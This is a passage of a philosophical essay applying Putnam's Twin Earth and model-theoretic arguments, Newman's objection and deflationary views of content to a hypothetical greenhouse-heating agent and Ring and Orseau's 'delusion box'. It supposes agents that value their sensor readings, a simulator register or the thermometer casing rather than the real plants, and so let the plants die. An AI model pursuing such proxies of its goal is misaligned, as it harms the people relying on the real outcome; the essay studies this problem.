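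Engineers create a version of Twin Earth whenever they train a controller in a simulator and then connect it to real equipment. If training alone fixed reference, a controller trained in a simulator and then used to heat a real tomato greenhouse would still have a goal about a register in the simulator's computer, even after someone had switched that computer off. That seems a good reason not to let training settle everything. In *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'*, Putnam wrote that he would translate the Twin Earth word simply as "water", and that whether he added a footnote about XYZ would depend on why he was translating. The move from simulator to greenhouse likewise matters to the tomato grower, though an engineer checking for software faults could ignore it.

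Putnam also applied externalism to a brain that has always been in a vat, with a computer supplying its experiences. Its word "vat" would refer to something in the simulation, so it could not think that it was in a real vat. He took this to show that we could not be brains in vats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* finds the argument uncompelling, since a person can consistently believe both that they might have been such a brain and that such a brain could not have thought it was in a vat.

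An agent that has always been inside a delusion box set up by someone else may be in the position of Putnam's brain in a vat. If so, any variable for a delusion box in its model refers at best to a simulated box. Ring and Orseau's agents, by contrast, send programs to their box and observe what it returns, so they are in causal contact with it and can represent the box they are using.

### Seven spoons

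One might try to avoid these questions by requiring only that things in the world be related to each other in the same way as the model's variables. Max Newman objected to a similar view in a 1928 review of Russell, pointing out that any collection with the right number of members has relations with any given structure.

Seven spoons can be given the same structure as the seven-step cycle in Hibbard's first example, without the random flips. The spoons are numbered 1 to 7, and spoon 1 follows spoon 7. Suppose s is true of spoons 1, 3, 4 and 5, r of spoons 2, 4, 5 and 6, and v of spoons 3, 5, 6 and 7. Then every rule of Hibbard's environment holds from one spoon to the next. For instance, r is true of a spoon exactly when s is true of the one before it. If "r" means only whatever has this place in the structure, the spoons have an r. *Is Structure Not Enough* states the consequence Newman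 drew, that the only thing left to discover about the world is how many things it contains.

Russell and Maxwell kept the terms for percepts fixed, so they did not rely on structure alone. This excludes the spoons, which do not produce the agent's readings, but little else. For example, while the box is off, let r* be true at a step whenever the agent saw s = 1 at the step before. If the readings follow the rules, r* is related to them in every way that r should be. William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman made the general point that if a theory is consistent, everything it implies about observations is true, and there are enough objects, then its Ramsey sentence is true. They concluded that Russell's realism collapses into a form of phenomenalism, on which theories with the same observational consequences are equally true.

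This is a serious problem for an agent whose utility is about "whatever plays the role of r". While the delusion box is on, the agent guesses r by running the cycle forward from the last state it saw. The guesses themselves therefore obey the rules, and the steps at which it guessed 1 can play the role of r. Every guess then counts as correct, even when the box has been on for so long that the guesses are no better than chance. Almost anything can play the role of a variable that is connected to no percept, like the one for the plants in the sealed room.

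The obvious reply is that r* is a made-up set, whereas the real r has effects. If r had been different, the next v would have been different. Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi suggest adding requirements of this kind, so that a theory's truth requires natural or causally significant properties, not just any properties. Demopoulos answers that claims about unnatural relations can be significant too. That may be true, but a designer who wants warm plants can do without such claims.

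Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two ways to read Newman. If we know only that some relations satisfy the theory, our knowledge amounts to a claim about the number of things. If our knowledge instead singles out the structure of the world's relations, it is far from trivial, although it leaves open what the related things are. An environment program seems closer to the second case, since it specifies every transition, but it would still fit anything that changed as the plants do.

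### Plants and permuted plants

Putnam later came to reject the idea that words have a single correct relation to the world, using arguments from model theory, the branch of logic that studies which sentences are true under different interpretations. In one argument, he defines cat* and mat* so that in the actual world cherries are cats* and trees are mats*, and "a cat* is on a mat*" is true in exactly the same possible worlds as "a cat is on a mat". What people say or believe to be true therefore cannot show that "cat" refers to cats rather than cats*.

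Suppose the greenhouse has three plants, A, B and C, each assigned its own spoon, and that A and B are warm. We can reinterpret "A", "B" and "C" as names for the plants' spoons, and "warm" as applying to a spoon if its plant is warm. "A is warm" is true under the new interpretation whenever it was true under the old one. A function that counts warm plants returns 2 under both.

Whatever this shows about words, it does not affect a utility function that ranks whole worlds. The count is the same under both interpretations in every possible world, so both rank the worlds the same way. An agent that pursued the permuted plants would therefore still have to keep the real plants warm.

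Another of Putnam's arguments would be a problem if it applied to agents. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any consistent theory is true under some interpretation. Putnam argued that for an ideal theory, one that passes every test we could set, some such interpretation also meets every reasonable condition for being the intended one, so the theory could not be false. For an agent, this would mean that the prediction "the plants are warm" could be true in a delusion box while the plants froze, provided the model passed every other test. The interpretation here changes to suit the facts, so it doesn't preserve the ranking of worlds.

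The natural response is that an interpretation has to respect causes, and it is cats rather than cherries that cause people to say "cat". Putnam once relied on causes himself, but the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism* describes how he came to treat causality as one more relation that needs interpreting. If a realist adds the sentence "words refer to what causes their use", that is "just more theory", and a suitably chosen interpretation can make this sentence true as well.

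Michael Devitt and David Lewis replied that an interpretation can make the description of a condition true without meeting the condition. This seems decisive for the greenhouse, where the requirement is that a wire run from a sensor near the plants to the agent, and reinterpreting the word "wire" does not connect them. Michael Resnick added that some conditions on an interpretation, such as making every sentence of the theory true, cannot be stated within a sufficiently rich theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the debate reports that most philosophers appear to side with Lewis and Resnick, but it leaves open whether newer versions of Putnam's argument by Igor Douven, Barry Taylor and Tim Button escape the objection.

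Lewis also held that some properties are more natural than others and make better candidates for reference. Tomato plants, for example, form a natural kind, unlike an arbitrary collection of cherries and spoons. An agent's prior works similarly when it favors programs with simple variables.

These replies rule out the spoons as referents but don't resolve the thermometer case. The temperature of the casing is as natural a property as the temperature of the leaves, and it is also a cause of the agent's readings. The arguments from causes and natural kinds exclude referents that weren't a serious concern, but leave the readings, the casing and the register as plausible candidates. An agent that pursued one of these would let the plants die.

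### Judging by the agent's choices

One can also drop the question of what the variable refers to and take a deflationary view, on which saying that an agent values plants just summarizes how it would choose across many environments. Demski comes close to this view when he reads optimization as structure. He ascribes purposes to Swampman because they predict Swampman's behavior, as the desire to win predicts a grandmaster's moves. Diacoumis describes such a view as treating a system as if its states had content, with no further fact about whether they do. *dialogue on what it means for something to have a function* raises the possibility of a representation theorem, which would prove that under certain conditions it is useful to see a structure as having beliefs.

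For many practical purposes, an engineer can find out what an agent values by observing its choices in varied environments, without a theory of reference. The engineer could run the agent program in a hundred greenhouses, some with broken thermometers, some with pictures within reach and some with a second camera. If the agent warms the plants whenever it has the means and the evidence to do so, even when this makes its readings worse, "it values the plants" is a better summary than "it values the readings". Interpretations that permute the plants don't undermine this method, since they predict the same choices.

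The summary depends on which environments the engineer includes. In simulations, the same program keeps a register at 1, so "it values whatever plays this role" covers greenhouses and simulations equally well. To separate the two, the engineer would have to show the agent both a greenhouse and the simulator, explain the difference, and let it spend its electricity on one of them. Its choice would depend on how its utility function applied to the enlarged model, and Hibbard gives no rule for this. For an agent raised in the box, there may be no fact about whether it values plants or registers until a designer writes such a rule. Admitting this seems better than using a theory of reference to settle the question from the agent's past.

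A deflationary account still leaves out some of what people want to explain. Two copies of the program send the same commands. One is in a greenhouse, and the other has been in a box since last week, when the box's owner left its real plants in the cold. The first copy's plants live and the second's die. We would naturally say that the first copy was right about its plants and the second was wrong. Their choices are identical, so the choices can't explain this difference. A deflationist can explain the deaths by describing the heater, the wires and the computer, but that doesn't explain what the second copy was wrong about.

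The sealed room is an even harder case. The agent decides whether to open the valve based on its prior, and it would make the same choice if the room were empty, so no pattern in its choices connects its variable to the particular plants inside. The owner would still think that the agent had helped or harmed the plants, and that it had succeeded or failed by its own standard.

The view also requires someone to summarize the agent's behavior. When an engineer reports that the agent values plants, the engineer's word "plants" must already refer to plants. If that reference too were only a useful summary of the engineer's behavior, another observer would have to give the summary, and that observer's words would also have to refer to something.
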